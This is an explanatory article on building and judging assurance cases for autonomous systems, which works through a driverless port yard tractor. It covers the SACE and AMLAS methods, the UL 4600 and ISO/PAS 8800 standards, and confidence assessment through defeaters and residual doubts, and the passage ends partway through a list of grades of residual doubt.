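# Assurance cases for autonomous systems: how they are built, who approves them and what regulators need to know

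## What is an assurance case?

An assurance case combines evidence with an organised line of reasoning to show that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. A case for acceptable safety is usually called a safety case. Engineers first wrote these cases for facilities such as nuclear reactors and oil platforms. They now also write them for autonomous systems, which make and carry out decisions towards a goal without full, direct human control. Some have begun to write them for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

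### Claims, arguments and evidence

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the source of the field's international vocabulary, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. It requires an assurance case to be auditable and to make a convincing and sound argument, supported by tangible evidence, in a given context. In logic, an argument is valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

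Nobody can confirm that much for a real machine. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the companion standard on how to structure a case, lists several sources of doubt: the supporting claims may not establish the main claim, the context may be wrong, and the evidence may be irrelevant or untrustworthy. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls the arguments in such cases inductive because they strongly suggest their conclusion without proving it. A reader can have at most justified confidence, which means belief that rests on sound reasons and has survived a serious search for reasons to doubt. A confidence assessment method is any procedure for judging, in words or numbers, how far to believe a case.

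The claim is the statement that needs support, and it must be true or false. ISO/IEC/IEEE expect it to name a property, the limits within which the property should stay, how long and under what conditions it should stay there, and how much uncertainty is permissible. "The memory board fails less than once in a thousand years of use" is a claim in this sense, but "the memory board is reliable" is not. Evidence is the facts that the reasoning relies on, such as test results, inspections, simulations and audits. Each item should come with a note of its scope, its assumptions and the credibility of whoever produced it. The argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

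### The yard tractor

Suppose a port wants a driverless tractor to tow trailers across a yard where staff also walk. The tractor travels at up to 20 km/h. Its developer's top claim is that the tractor injures people on foot no more often than a human-driven tractor does. Three subclaims support this claim, each with one piece of evidence.

- The tractor detects people. Evidence: results of trials in the yard with staff standing, walking and crouching, by day and by night.
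- It stops in time. Evidence: measured stopping distances at 20 km/h with the heaviest trailers, on dry and wet ground.
- It stays within its operational design domain, that is, the conditions in which the developer designed it to work and for which the case holds (here the marked yard, the speed limit and a minimum visibility). Evidence: records of tests in which the tractor met the yard boundary or thick fog and halted.

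The subclaims depend on one another. Stopping distance is the distance covered while reacting plus the distance covered while braking, or d = vt + v²/2a, where v is speed, t is reaction time and a is the rate of slowing. At 20 km/h the tractor covers about 5.6 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then slows at 3 metres per second squared, it stops in about 8 metres. With a heavy load on wet ground and half that braking, it needs about 13 metres. The subclaim that the tractor detects people therefore has to mean that it detects them at least 13 metres ahead. If a trial put everyone at 10 metres, the detection and braking subclaims could each look well supported without showing that the tractor would stop in time under those conditions.

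The three subclaims, even if all true, also do not fully establish the top claim. When the tractor turns, its trailer can cut the corner and hit someone standing beside the tractor's path, even if the tractor detected that person and had no reason to stop. A specific reason like this to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning is called a defeater. The developer might answer it with a new subclaim about turning. If the doubt remains and someone knowingly accepts it, it becomes a residual doubt. The comparison with human-driven tractors also needs support, because none of the three pieces of evidence shows how often those tractors injure people in such a yard.

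### Two ways to draw the argument

Early safety cases were long prose documents whose reasoning was hard to follow. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported in a 1995 study of industrial cases, quoted by Rushby, that they always had to annotate and cross-reference a case to find its argument. Once they had found it, the argument was often convincing.

Two graphical notations emerged in response. Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and a user group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club now maintains it through the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The British consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE). Both draw on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed everyday arguments into a claim, the grounds for it, a warrant that justifies the step from grounds to claim, and backing for the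 warrant. *The future of goal-based assurance cases* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra) equates the grounds with CAE's evidence, and the warrant and backing together with its argument.

| Item in the tractor case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| "The tractor stops in time" | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| "Argue over each way the tractor could hit someone" | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
| The stopping-distance report | Solution (circle) | Evidence |
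| Definition of the operational design domain | Context (rounded box) | Text attached to the claim |
| "The hazard list includes every credible way of hitting someone" | Assumption (oval marked A) | Side condition on the argument |
| Why a human-driven tractor is a fair benchmark | Justification (oval marked J) | Part of the argument's text |

GSN has two kinds of link. A line with a solid arrowhead runs from a goal to whatever supports it, and a line with a hollow arrowhead connects a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions or justifications. Loops are not allowed, so no goal can end up supporting itself. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument deliberately left undeveloped.

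CAE has fewer symbols, and its arrows point the other way, from support to claim. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* also lets users leave out the argument node and link support directly to a claim where the intended readers will understand the step without help. Rushby sees a larger difference in emphasis, as GSN users focus more on the argument's overall structure while CAE users write more about why each step holds. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) lists five standard steps from which CAE users build an argument, and the tractor case can use them all. Concretion gives a vague term a precise meaning, for example by defining "injures" as "causes an injury that needs first aid". Decomposition splits the top claim into its subclaims. Substitution transfers a claim from one object to an equivalent one, such as from the prototype to the production model.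 Calculation or proof gives the stopping distance, and evidence incorporation links the trial report to the claim about detection.

The choice of notation matters less than the content, and ISO/IEC/IEEE require neither notation. SCSC warn that drawing an argument in GSN does not show that it is true. A neat diagram can even make readers overconfident, a criticism the inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, made of the aircraft's safety case.

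### Prescriptive rules and goals

Lawmakers can protect people from a machine by prescribing how to build and run it, or they can set a goal and leave the maker to show that the machine meets it. Prescriptive rules are the older kind. In 1862 a broken pump beam blocked the only shaft at Hartley Colliery in England, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam, a rule that an inspector could check by counting them.

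Detailed rules and engineering codes have a respectable record. Rushby reports that British boilers exploded 561 times in the ten years from 1866 and 317 times in the ten years from 1886, although working pressures had risen and more boilers were probably in use. Contemporaries credited better design, operation and manufacture. But rule-makers write each rule after an accident, and they cannot write one for a machine that nobody has built yet. A pass also shows only that the item met the listed requirements on the day of the test. Stroud shows the certificate of a BMW that passed Britain's annual roadworthiness test in April 2026 with a nail in one tyre and a cracked lamp.

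Under goal-based regulation, the maker chooses the evidence but must also supply the argument. Some standards fall between this approach and prescriptive regulation. DO-178C, the guideline for airliner software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, but its drafters left out the reasoning for why those objectives are sufficient. It has still served well. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, as distinct from faulty requirements for the software.

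Bishop and colleagues accept that compliance with standards works where a field is stable and has long experience to draw on, and they recommend explicit goals where technology changes quickly. In a third approach, the maker shows that known vulnerabilities do no harm. They expect a real case to mix all three. The tractor's developer could meet an existing standard for the brakes, argue from goals for the detection of people, and test separately for a known weakness, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. Perhaps only the developer and the regulator ever read a custom-made case, so it may get less scrutiny than a published guideline that a whole industry examines. Rushby therefore wants most cases to start from templates that a wide community has already reviewed.

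### How safety cases spread in Britain

Nuclear engineers were the first to write safety cases. They began in the late 1950s, after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and a 1965 law made the practice compulsory. These cases were narratives that described a reactor's design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, Britain considered adopting an American type of reactor with computers in its emergency shutdown system, and the engineers found that they had no good way to fit computers into the narrative. According to Rushby, they responded by requiring an explicit argument linking the evidence to the safety goals.

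Meanwhile, a government committee under Lord Robens recommended in 1972 that those who create risks should control them, under regulations that set goals. Parliament then changed the general law with the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. That year an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and officials drafted rules that would have required operators of hazardous sites to produce something close to a safety case. The European Community built on this draft after the dioxin release at Seveso in Italy.

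Offshore oil and gas was still under an older permit system on 6 July 1988, when the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded and 167 people died. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and recommended goal-based safety cases. The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. An offshore operator must now show that it has identified the major accident hazards and reduced the risks to people as low as is reasonably practicable.

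Rushby reports that reportable accidents offshore fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade. However, the safety case was not the only change. A minister told Parliament that there had been four sets of new offshore safety regulations since Cullen reported in 1990 (Hansard, 1996), and the accident figures alone cannot separate their effects.

Rail and defence also adopted safety cases. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* lists both, alongside offshore oil and nuclear power, as fields that explicitly require them. A new version of the Ministry of Defence's safety standard, Def Stan 00-56, introduced goal-based justification and explicit safety arguments for software. Bishop and colleagues, who helped to write that part, conceded that many people in the field still preferred prescriptive rules. The idea has since spread beyond engineering plant. After the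 Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, owners and managers of higher-risk residential buildings were required to keep what Stroud regards as a safety case in all but name.

### Who takes part

The developer of the yard tractor designs it and normally writes most of the case. The operator, here the port company, runs it day to day and controls much of what the case assumes, such as where staff may walk and who repaints the yard markings. An independent assessor, a person or body outside the development team, examines the case and reports on it but may have no power to approve anything. The regulator is a public body with legal power over whether and how people may use the system.

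Approval is the decision, by an accountable person or authority, that the system may go into use. It usually has conditions and can be withdrawn. The regulator does not always make this decision. ISO/IEC/IEEE note that in a simple two-party deal the buyer often has the authority to approve, so the port company might approve the tractor itself. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules, and the regulator acts only afterwards. Whoever decides needs competence, which is the ability to do the job to a recognised standard. Competence is made up of many competencies, which are individual items of knowledge and skill. One case may not suit every reader, and ISO/IEC/IEEE expect a case for regulators to differ from one for service developers, even when both concern the same system.

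### What autonomy changes

ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish between assurance that the specification meets real needs and assurance that the finished system meets the specification. Much traditional software assurance concentrates on the second. Engineers write requirements, refine them into code and check each level against the one above. This still works for the tractor's brakes, but it fails early for its detection of people, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like to a camera, or of the right response to every situation in the yard. The specification would have to cover, for example, a worker kneeling behind a wheel to free a strap and one carrying a sheet of plywood that hides everything above the knees.

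When a component such as a detector has no specification, developers train it on examples instead. Its behaviour comes from data, so a reviewer cannot trace it line by line to a requirement. The assurance case therefore needs other forms of argument for that component, and engineers have developed some of these into reusable patterns for machine learning.

The yard is a more open environment than the inside of a reactor's shutdown system, because visitors, new kinds of cargo and unusual weather arrive without notice. The operational design domain limits this variety, but someone must still argue that the tractor recognises when it has left the domain. It is also much harder to defend the assumption that the developer has found every credible hazard.

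*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2021) names very rapid development as a new challenge, alongside major functions that depend on machine learning. Engineers have always had to revise a case when a system's design, use or surroundings change. A reactor's design might stay fixed for years, but the tractor's developer may retrain the detector every month. After each retraining, the old yard trials are evidence about a detector the tractor no longer uses.

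## How is a case built for a system that learns and acts on its own?

Engineers at the University of York have written two methods for building such a case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers any component trained on data. For the yard tractor, the developer would use SACE to work from a description of the yard down to requirements on each subsystem, then use AMLAS for the pedestrian detector. Both methods supplement ordinary safety engineering, which is still needed for hazards such as brake hose failures and battery fires.

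### Arguments with blanks

Each method comes with safety argument patterns, which are GSN templates with blanks for the details of a particular system. One SACE pattern contains a claim that the developer has sufficiently reduced the risk of {hazardous scenario}, and the developer completes a copy for every scenario on the list. Small black squares, called assurance claim points, mark where the case needs a further argument about confidence. The list of hazardous scenarios has one because an incomplete list would undermine every argument that depends on it.

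Patterns save work and spread good practice, and they could become the kind of widely reviewed template that Rushby wanted. But *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS, warns that engineers can also reuse an argument where it does not apply. A developer who fills in the blanks in a pattern still has to find support for the resulting claims.

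### SACE: the whole vehicle

The top claim in SACE is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims support it, one about operation inside the conditions the developer designed for and one about operation outside them. The rest of the argument comes from SACE's eight stages.

The developer starts by describing the operating context (stage 1), which covers what the tractor does by itself, its operational design domain (which SACE calls the operational domain model) and the scenarios it will meet there. The developer also claims that this description is complete and correct. The level of detail matters. A description of an office that lists only "walls" omits that some are translucent, and a laser scanner may not detect those. For a shuttle bus, Hawkins and colleagues want children and adults listed separately. But too much detail produces more combinations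 than anyone can analyse.

Stage 2 identifies hazardous scenarios, each made up of what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. For example, the tractor is towing a trailer along a lane, a worker is in the lane, and the tractor keeps its speed. To find these scenarios, the developer takes each decision in turn and tabulates what is really there, what the software has registered and which options are open. The table also helps the developer find less obvious cases. If the lane is empty but the software registers a worker, the tractor may brake hard and the vehicle behind may hit it. This stage adds to the assurance case the claim that the developer has identified every hazardous scenario. Nobody can prove that for an open yard, so the developer supports the claim with the analysis itself and with independent review or simulation.

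In stage 3 the developer writes the safe operating concept, a set of requirements on the behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as "The tractor shall stop before it reaches a person in its path". It does not include requirements on individual components, such as brake pressure. The developer also claims that meeting these requirements would sufficiently reduce the risk of every scenario from stage 2. The concept can include a reduced operating domain for when something fails. For instance, if the tractor lost its long-range sensor, the developer might limit it to 8 km/h. At that speed it stops in under 3 metres even with a heavy load on wet ground, so short-range sensors could be enough.

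The next three stages repeat at every level of the design, from the vehicle through its subsystems to single components such as a camera. Stage 4 adds the claim that the safety requirements at each level preserve the intent of those above. The developer has to explain why each lower requirement is enough, not just record a link between it and the one above. Stage 5 adds the claim that the design can meet its requirements. The developer has to justify the choice of backup components, since a second camera of the same type adds little if low sun dazzles both, and also justify how the system recovers from faults and how it is monitored while running.

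Stage 6 deals with hazardous failures, because a design can satisfy all its requirements and still do something else that is dangerous. Analysts look for such behaviour with prompt words such as "part of", which leads them to consider a detector that registers only part of an object. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "erroneous but credible" for autonomous systems. In the yard, these prompts might lead analysts to consider a detector that mistakes the legs of a worker carrying plywood for a pair of bollards. The stage adds the claim that the developer has found such failures and dealt with each one.

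Stage 7 covers operation outside the context. The developer must show that the tractor recognises the boundary of its operational design domain, crosses it safely and remains sufficiently safe beyond it. Boundaries are often vague. For a farm robot designed for rain but not snow, there is no clear moment when sleet becomes snow. Sensors may also measure a condition only indirectly, as when a car judges that rain is too heavy because its automatic wipers are on their fast setting. Handing control to a person is also difficult. Hawkins and colleagues report that a driver can take around 35 seconds to steer an autonomous car steadily after taking over, and in that time the tractor would cover nearly 200 metres at full speed. The tractor could stop instead, but only in a safe place, and not under a working crane, for example.

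Verification (stage 8) supplies evidence from tests, simulation or mathematical proof that the system meets its requirements. The pattern requires more than a list of passed tests. The developer also has to argue that the tests cover the operating context, that the test platform resembles the real tractor and that the testers' work is trustworthy. With a proof, the doubts are instead whether the mathematical model resembles the tractor and whether the proved property captures the requirement. Version 1.1 of SACE, issued in July 2026, mainly revised this stage.

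SACE covers only work done before a system goes into use. It also covers only single systems, so it would not be enough for a fleet of tractors that coordinate with one another. It assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined.

### AMLAS: the trained component

Suppose the tractor uses a neural network to detect people in camera images. The first step in AMLAS is to set the scope by stating what the detector must do for the vehicle, without referring to machine learning. The argument must then show that the detector meets this requirement, first in development and then in the vehicle.

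The next stage translates the need into safety requirements that developers can measure. Some cover performance (how often the output is right) and others robustness (how well performance holds up when conditions change). In an example from Paterson and colleagues, a stop-sign detector must correctly detect a sign in 95 per cent of frames where one stands within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They convert all three into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many real objects the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit. The detector must reach 0.90 across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. This stage adds the claim that the requirements validly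 translate the original need.

Developers next divide their data into three sets, one to train the network, one to compare candidates and one kept back for verification. They then claim that all three are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough. Pictures from an aerial camera would not be relevant to a vehicle, and a set of pictures taken only by day would not be complete. The labels that people attach to the pictures must also be accurate. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when the labels came from specialists resolving their disagreements instead of from a majority vote.

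In the model learning stage, the developer argues that the type of network, its settings and the training process were suitable, and logs the decisions. If several trained networks meet the requirements, the developer has to justify the choice between them, for example when one misses fewer people and another raises fewer false alarms.

The next step, verification, is a separate attempt to make the chosen network fail, using data its developers have not seen. They must not see it because developers can always train a network to get a particular picture right without fixing the general weakness that the picture exposed. Retraining the tractor's detector every month makes it hard to keep the data hidden. Once the developers have studied and trained on last month's failures, those pictures are no longer an independent test, and verification needs new ones. Mathematical proof can help in a few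 places, for instance by showing that a small disturbance to an image will not change the output, but Paterson and colleagues say these techniques do not yet scale to the size of many industrial networks.

The deployment stage adds the claim that the detector still meets the original need once it is in the vehicle. The onboard computer may run only a compressed version of the network, so the developer has to repeat the verification tests on that version. Monitoring continues during use because it can reveal hazards the designers missed. For example, after a prostate cancer tool assured with AMLAS was deployed, its users found that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard the designers had not listed.

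Several groups have applied AMLAS. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg and colleagues built a full case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system and counted 34 items of safety evidence that the process generates. Others have used AMLAS for a wildfire alert system and for software that recommends treatment for sepsis. These projects show that teams can carry out the process in quite different fields, but not that it makes the systems safer. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it produces a clear case, and they limit it mainly to networks trained on labelled examples, which excludes large language models.

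### The argument for the tractor's detector

The tractor's top claim compares it with human-driven tractors, so the developer first needs their injury rate. Suppose the port's records suggest one injury in 200,000 hours of human driving, and that someone is in a tractor's path about once every ten hours. That is one injury per 20,000 approaches to a person. If the developer allots half of this rate to the detector and the rest to the brakes and everything else, the detector can miss at most one person in 40,000, cautiously assuming that every miss causes an injury. The main claims for the detector could then be as follows.

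- Need: the detector reports people in the tractor's path early enough for the tractor to stop.
- Missed detections: in at least 39,999 of every 40,000 approaches, the detector reports the person in three successive frames, within half a metre of their true position, while the person is still more than 13 metres away.
- False alarms: the detector causes no more than one needless stop in an eight-hour shift.
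- Data coverage: the verification data include at least 50 separate approaches for every combination of posture, concealment, clothing, light and weather that can occur in the yard, filmed from the tractor's own camera position. Nobody who trained the detector has seen them.
- Deployment: the version on the tractor's computer performs as well as the version in the tests, and the operator reports every miss to the developer.

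The case includes the false-alarm claim because a detector could otherwise meet the second claim by reporting a person in every frame, which would stop the tractor from ever moving.

### Turning "safe" into a number

The figure of one in 40,000 is less precise than it looks because it depends on several assumptions. The port may not have recorded minor injuries. People may behave differently around a driverless tractor, perhaps stepping out more readily because they expect it to stop. The even split between the detector and the rest of the vehicle is just a choice.

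The claim about missed detections counts approaches to a person rather than frames, because a frame count doesn't show whether the detector keeps missing the same people. Suppose two detectors each have a 5 per cent miss rate. The first misses every twentieth frame, whoever is in front of it, and this does no harm because the next frames make up for it. The second detects 95 per cent of people in every frame but never detects the other 5 per cent, perhaps because they are crouching. A vehicle using it could drive into one person in twenty. If the tester pooled all the frames, both detectors would pass a requirement to detect people in 95 per cent of them.

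A combined score hides even more. Hawkins and colleagues warned in 2021 that relying too heavily on one measure can lead to the acceptance of a system that meets its criteria but still behaves in unintended ways. The stop-sign example nevertheless ends in a single score of 0.90. Paterson and colleagues require the developer to show that this score is enough to ensure all three original requirements are met, but the example omits that demonstration, which is the part a sceptical reader would most want to see.

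This stems from what Hawkins and colleagues call a "semantic gap", the distance between what people implicitly want from a component and the explicit requirements that developers can test. A human driver fills the gap with judgement, but when a machine drives, someone has to write that judgement down in advance, including how much risk is tolerable. The Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority.

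An average can also hide who bears the risk. The tractor might injure fewer people overall but more of the mechanics who kneel beside trailers. Judging its risk scenario by scenario, as Hawkins and colleagues describe for cars, would reveal this. They also point out that the engineers who decide whether a car's risk is acceptable are usually not the people exposed to it.

### Showing that the data match the yard

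The coverage claim can at least be checked by counting. Four postures, three degrees of concealment, two kinds of clothing, four kinds of light and three kinds of weather make 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 288 combinations for the yard. Filming fifty approaches for each would be a large job, but the resulting 14,400 would still be too few to confirm a miss rate of one in 40,000. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A systematic check would reveal gaps, such as having no photographs of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning.

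But a count can find gaps only in the categories that someone thought to include. The worker with the sheet of plywood does not fit any of the 288 combinations very well, and the table could be full without including a picture of such a worker. Hawkins and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where a model for detecting acute kidney failure was trained on data overwhelmingly from men (93.6 per cent), although doctors would use it for women too. Its developers needed an explicit requirement on the balance between the sexes in the data.

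Developers can give weak reasons for treating two settings as alike. In the stop-sign example, a different camera took the training pictures, and this is justified on the grounds that its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. But cameras with the same resolution can respond differently to glare. The example also uses synthetic pictures to make up for a shortage of heavy rain. The strength of that approach depends on how well developers can show that synthetic rain affects the detector as real rain does.

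The tractor's developer could get better evidence by having people drive the tractor around the yard for some months with its cameras recording. Reviewers could then count the people on film who fitted none of the categories. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a similar check of scenarios against field data. If one person in 200 fitted no category, the coverage claim would be in doubt, whatever the table showed. If everyone fitted one, the claim would be stronger, but only for the seasons, cargo and working habits of those months.

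### What the standards require

The York methods are voluntary guidance. UL 4600 is a standard devoted to safety cases for autonomous products. The American organisation Underwriters Laboratories published it in 2020 and added material on heavy trucks in the third edition, in March 2023. The developer must write a case for the whole product, covering its hazards, machine learning and maintenance, and the people around it. The standard provides long lists of topics to consider, some of which the developer can set aside by giving a reason. It also requires an independent assessment, and measurements during use that would reveal a false claim. It does not set a maximum accident rate, a number of test miles or a minimum score for a detector.

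ISO/PAS 8800 has a narrower scope and covers machine learning in more detail. The International Organization for Standardization published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a format used when an industry needs a document before a full international standard is ready. It covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles and builds on two earlier standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctioning electronics and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera is dazzled. Developers have to derive the AI component's requirements from the vehicle's, specify and check their data, test the component, plan how to monitor it in use and bring the results together in an assurance argument. Much of this resembles AMLAS, and Paterson and colleagues list the specification among the guidance that AMLAS has supported. Developers have to choose the metric, the threshold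 and the amount of data themselves, and justify those choices.

ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 complement each other. A developer who used only ISO/PAS 8800 would still need an argument for the rest of the vehicle. UL 4600 covers a thorough set of topics but leaves the developer to choose a method for many of them. A tractor that never leaves a private yard may fall outside ISO/PAS 8800. Neither document settles whether one miss in 40,000 is acceptable or whether 50 approaches per combination are enough.

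### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly extends the argument beyond the component. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects the York methods in one structure (BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded). It places an ethics argument at the top, a system argument that uses SACE patterns below it, and below that an AMLAS argument for models with a specific purpose and a separate argument for general-purpose models.

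The ethics argument is the main addition for the tractor. It treats safety as one of several values and requires the developer to justify any trade-off between them to the people affected or their representatives. For example, the months of filming in the yard would improve the evidence on data coverage but put the port's staff under constant surveillance. SACE doesn't cover that conflict because it takes the acceptance criteria as given. BIG lets the developer argue about the conflict within the case but has no rule for resolving it.

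"Integrated" means that a change in one part of the argument should be reflected in the others. Habli and colleagues give the example of software that recommends treatment for sepsis. A doctor's concern about giving a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose pressure is already high becomes a penalty in the model's training, and a reader should be able to trace the concern to the penalty and back. "Grounded" means that the technical evidence has to relate to a hazard, so high accuracy counts for little until someone shows which harm it prevents.

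*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) offers a common vocabulary and a set of templates. It divides claims into assertions, constraints and statements about capability, and distinguishes five types of argument and seven families of evidence. The categories deliberately overlap, so they help an author see what kind of reasoning a case relies on, but not whether that reasoning is good. The tractor's top claim, for instance, relies on a comparative argument. Lee and colleagues observe that many AI systems are judged against people or older systems that were never formally certified, which is true of the port's human drivers. Showing that the tractor matches those drivers would establish that it is no worse than before, but not that it is safe.

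Four patterns address problems that seldom arose in older safety cases: capabilities that developers discover only by testing, the lack of an agreed right answer to test against, continual change in the model, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. The approach was tried out on a government system for evaluating tenders, so its value for moving machinery is not yet known.

Their point about continual change still applies to the tractor. They describe applications that depend on another company's model, which that company may change without notice. If the tractor's developer had built the detector on such a model, a change to it could make even a careful case out of date. The developer would need a contract that fixed the model's version, or would have to repeat the verification and deployment stages after every change, which it could do only if the supplier announced each one.

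## What makes confidence in a case justified?

A developer who has put evidence under every claim in the tractor's case may feel sure that the tractor is safe. Whether it is safe and whether the developer has good reasons to think so are separate questions. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, illustrates the difference with a puzzle that the philosopher Bertrand Russell posed in 1912. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. It is, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. A clock is normally a good reason to believe what time it is, but Alice was right by luck. Rushby says that in an assurance case, she would be at fault for not considering that the clock might have stopped.

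The developer could be in Alice's position. Suppose everyone in the yard trials wore a high-visibility vest, and the detector happens to work just as well on people in dark coats. The developer's belief that it detects people is true, but the trials gave no reason to believe it of people in dark coats. A developer can also test carefully, reason well and still be wrong, because good reasoning "is no guarantee of truth" (Haugen, 2025, *Building Confidence*).

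A reviewer cannot check the top claim directly, so they have to judge the reasons given for it. The developer's certainty is a poor guide because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports a belief rather than information that could refute it. Rushby calls confirmation bias the main objection to assurance cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists it among the weaknesses of current practice, along with engineers writing cases after the fact or treating them as paperwork.

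### Indefeasibility

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, a co-founder of Adelard, take their test of justification from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. The test is whether a belief is indefeasible, meaning that its holder has considered everything that could count against it so thoroughly that no new information would change the judgement. Nobody can be certain of that, so Rushby's more realistic version requires only that the people concerned cannot imagine any information that would. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) adds that some doubts may remain, provided the developer has identified them and is confident that they would not change the decision. In practice, the developer has to look for every credible doubt, examine it, and either remove it or knowingly accept it.

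Rushby accepts that a safety case as a whole can never be certain, but he wants each reasoning step in a finished case to be deductive, so that the subclaims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. For example, the step from "the developer has dealt with each hazard on the list" to "the developer has dealt with every hazard" fails if the list is incomplete. The developer can repair it by adding a subclaim that the list is complete. This doesn't make the list any more complete, but Rushby denies that it is a trick, because reviewers now know to ask how the developer looked for hazards and how well that method has worked before. In his view, a developer who uses a step that only suggests its conclusion is admitting that some unknown doubt exists.

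Indefeasibility also suits some systems better than others, because it assumes that engineers can predict how the system will behave in its surroundings and that enough effort will give them almost complete insight into that behaviour. Rushby finds this credible only in highly constrained settings, such as traditional aircraft systems. Even these aircraft may have as many as 30 separately certified control laws for different conditions, because a single law that adapted itself would be too hard to predict. A detector that the developer retrains every month, in a yard that strangers visit, is far less constrained than a traditional aircraft system.

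Rushby suggests claiming less for such systems. Engineers can pair an unpredictable component with a simple one that they fully understand, which takes over when the system nears the edge of safe behaviour. On the tractor, the simple component might be a laser scanner that triggers the brakes whenever anything solid is within stopping distance. It would cause many needless stops, but engineers could come much closer to indefeasible confidence in it than in a neural network.

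### Four ways of examining a case

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging cases, uses two positive and two negative perspectives to assess confidence in a case. The positive perspectives are whether the argument is sound and, optionally, how probable its conclusion is, though assessing that probability raises its own difficulties. The negative perspectives are the doubts that people have raised and the doubts that remain at the end.

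Software can check part of the argument's soundness by confirming that every claim has some support. People have to judge whether the support is good, and Assurance 2.0 requires them to separate what the evidence measures from the useful conclusion they want to draw from it. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the Second World War. Returning American aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armour for the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes, because the count included only aircraft that had returned and so showed where an aircraft could survive being hit.

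For the tractor, the measured claim is that the detector reported the staff in the trials, and the useful claim is that it reports anyone in the tractor's path. One way to test the link is to ask how likely the evidence would be if the useful claim were false. The statistician I. J. Good's measure does this by comparing two probabilities:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Here E is the evidence and C is the claim. A detector that responded only to the reflective strips on the vests would pass the trials as easily as one that recognised people in any clothing. If the probability of passing is 0.9 for both, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the trials do not distinguish the two detectors. In trials with ordinary clothes, the probability might be 0.9 for the detector that recognises people and 0.01 for the one that responds to the strips, giving a ratio of 90. Bloomfield and Rushby are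 content for reviewers to use the idea without the numbers.

On the negative side, anyone can attach a defeater to any part of the argument. Until someone resolves it, the claim it challenges and every claim that depends on that one, up to the top, count as unsupported. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this rule to AI models and concludes that a case is incomplete until its developers have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. An unsupported claim may still be true. Even if the detector fails on people in dark coats, the tractor might injure fewer people than a human driver would. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, warn against inferring that a conclusion is false just because one of its premises is.

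If a defeater proves correct, the developer has to change the case, and perhaps the tractor, or justify accepting the doubt. If it proves mistaken, the developer can remove it from the argument but keep it in the file as commentary. To counter confirmation bias, developers should also raise doubts about their own work. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes doing this with counterclaims and counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion.

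A residual doubt needs a justification of its own. The developer must show that the chance of having misjudged it, combined with the worst possible consequence, is below a threshold of concern. Bloomfield and Rushby use four grades:

- Significant: the doubt exceeds the threshold by itself, so it cannot remain.
- Minor: it falls below the threshold, but many such doubts together might exceed it. Ten may be tolerable where a hundred would not be.
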